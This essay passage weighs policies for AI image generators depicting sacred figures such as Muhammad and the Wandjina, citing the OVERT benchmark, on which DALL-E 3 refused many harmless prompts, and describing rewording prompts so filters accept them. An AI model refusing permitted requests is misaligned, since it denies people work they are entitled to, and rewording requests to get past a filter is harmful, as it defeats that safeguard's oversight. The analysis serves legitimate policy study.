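An invented example shows how much that decision matters. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests for pictures of Muhammad, and 50 of them are meant to mock him. Refusing every request stops all 50 but also turns away the other 950. A filter that catches 80% of the mocking requests and wrongly blocks 4% of the rest stops 40 (0.80 × 50) and turns away 38 (0.04 × 950).

| Policy | Mocking pictures produced | Other requests turned away | Pictures that break a strict subject rule |
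|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Filter | 10 | 38 | 922 |
| Blanket refusal | 0 | 950 | 0 |

If only mockery is wrong, the best policy depends on how bad a mocking picture is compared with a needless refusal. If one mocking picture is as bad as *w* needless refusals, the total harm is 50*w* for free generation, 10*w* + 38 for the filter and 950 for blanket refusal. The filter beats free generation when *w* is above 0.95. It beats blanket refusal until *w* reaches about 91, so a company that prefers blanket refusal to this filter must think one mocking picture is worse than turning away 91 people who meant no insult.

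But under a strict subject rule, nobody may depict the Prophet for any purpose, so all 1,000 requests are violations. The filter lets 922 of them through. Blanket refusal makes no mistakes, because it is now right to refuse the 950 people who were wronged under the first count. Which count is correct depends on whether the rule binds the people asking, and better engineering can't settle that.

Real filters have also performed worse than the invented one. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators with 1,800 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous and 1,785 harmful ones. DALL-E 3, through OpenAI's developer interface, refused 18.5% of the harmless prompts and 57.2% of the harmful ones. At those rates, it would refuse about 29 of the 50 mocking requests and about 176 of the other 950.

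The researchers chose harmless prompts that were likely to be refused, so these rates overstate how often the systems refused harmless requests in ordinary use. The systems are also old now. But those that were safer on harmful prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones. A company that adopted the middle policy could expect the same trade-off. In trying to block mockery, it would also refuse some respectful requests, particularly those whose wording resembled an insult.

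Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting harmless prompts so that the filters would accept them. Refusals generally fell, but the new wording often changed the meaning. Among prompts that touched on illegal activities, only 44% kept their original meaning after rewriting. Veiling Muhammad would similarly give the art-history student a different picture from the one the exercise called for.

### Settings by region, user and operator

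A company can apply different policies in different places. Cheng and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 refused 51.7% of the harmless prompts sent through ChatGPT's website, nearly three times the rate for developers. They suspected that OpenAI used the same filters for both groups but with stricter settings for the general public.

Regional settings are easy to apply, because a company can usually tell which country a request comes from. They suit national laws, so Grok could refuse to draw Muhammad in Pakistan and draw him in the United States. But they work much less well for religious rules, because believers who disagree often live in the same country. A follower of al-Sistani in Pakistan would be refused a picture that his own authority permits, while a Sunni in Chicago would see no change. A religious setting for each country would also tend to impose the majority's rule on everyone else,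 which is the bias Mahmood found in public-order laws.

A regional setting would do even less for the Wandjina. If a company blocked the figures only in Australia, a factory in another country could generate them, print the T-shirts and ship them to a shop in the Kimberley.

User settings let people choose which rule applies to them. A Muslim parent could turn off pictures of prophets on a child's account. The devotee could name her lineage and receive the form of Krishna it teaches, so the company wouldn't have to choose who speaks for all Hindus. But settings can't restrain people who don't want to follow the rule, and the shop would leave the Wandjina setting off.

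Storing such choices is also risky. A record of who has turned off pictures of prophets is close to a list of Muslims, which a government could use to persecute them. Keeping the setting on the user's own device would reduce this risk.

An operator is an organisation that builds its own product on a company's model. A mosque school could forbid pictures of the Prophet in its app, and a museum could allow them for teaching. A diocese could restrict its app to icons the bishop has approved. The arts centre at Mowanjum knows its artists personally, so it could run an account that produces images of Wandjinas for them while the public version refuses.

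The tourist shop could also become an operator, so a company that respected the elders' rule could not let every operator switch that rule off. Operators could add restrictions freely, but they would need the custodians' permission to remove this one.

An operator would also want to know how often a filter misapplies its rule. Cheng and colleagues generated their test prompts from written instructions, so they could produce a new set by changing the instructions. In one trial they limited the copyright prompts to works by dead authors, and the subjects changed from video games and software to *Hamlet* and Van Gogh. A diocese could use the same method to generate several hundred requests for images of saints, and have its own icon painters grade the filter's decisions before parishes start using the app.

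### What companies have asked religious bodies

AI companies held many talks with religious groups in 2026, mostly about the moral character of chatbots. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes a meeting in late March between Anthropic and around 15 religious thinkers. They discussed Claude's constitution, the written principles Anthropic uses to train the chatbot. In late April, Anthropic met people from several traditions, including Judaism, Hinduism, Sikhism and the Greek Orthodox Church. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part in the talks, thought the company was sincere. He also recalled "a question of what do we do with this information".

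Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports an experiment, unrelated to sacred images, that was inspired by a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. Researchers gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to receive a short reminder of its ethical commitments. In several internal tests, versions with the tool misbehaved markedly less often, though the company was still working out whether the reminder or the pause made the difference.

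Anthropic and OpenAI also sent representatives to New York on 30 April for the first roundtable of the Faith-AI Covenant, a project of the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities in Geneva. The organisers hope companies will commit to a shared set of principles, which would not be legally binding. According to CP24 (2026), the religious participants included the Sikh Coalition, the Hindu Temple Society of North America and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America. All three represent traditions with a stake in sacred images. The SGPC had emailed AI companies nine months earlier to complain about pictures of the Gurus.

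CP24 found it unclear how far companies act on what faith leaders tell them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called such efforts a distraction "at best". The third roundtable, in Nairobi on 13 October, focused on young people, extremism and African languages, according to Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026). These talks do not seem to have led any company to announce a change in how it treats sacred images.

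Some of what companies hope to learn from religion would help little with sacred images. Fauria (2026), in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. No picture of Jesus could be a compromise between the Orthodox position and that of Protestants who forbid such pictures. If views were weighted by population, those of the three peoples who paint the Wandjina would have almost no influence.

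The anthropologist Webb Keane told Fauria that people conventionally think of religion as a rule book, an idea that comes from religions based on scripture. His criticism also applies to policy-adaptive filters, which need a written rule. An engineer can easily write "no pictures of the Prophet", but would find it much harder to put into a policy what the women in Perth said about the songs, language and country that belong with a Wandjina.

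Companies could also consult ordinary members instead of leaders. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups for Google Research with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants suggested subjects for prompts, then discussed the pictures four image models produced. They expected accuracy when a subject had an established form, such as a famous mosque, but didn't expect one correct picture of a South Asian family. Focus groups could include the women and lower-caste Hindus whom official religious bodies tend to leave out. Qadri and colleagues didn't achieve this, because they recruited English speakers, many of them academics, and didn't select for caste or class.

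The clearest case of an AI company deferring to a named authority over images comes from outside religion. In October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in its video generator, Sora, after his estate complained. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) quotes the company as saying that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over the use of their likeness. The complaint concerned disrespectful videos, but the pause covered all depictions of King, so a teacher could not make a dignified one for a lesson either.

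According to Blavity, OpenAI also said that "authorized representatives or estate owners" could ask it to keep a person's likeness out of Sora's cameos. The three peoples who descend from the Wandjina could fairly claim to be the family, if OpenAI counted an ancestral spirit as a person. Muhammad has many living descendants but no estate, so it is unclear who could make that request for him.
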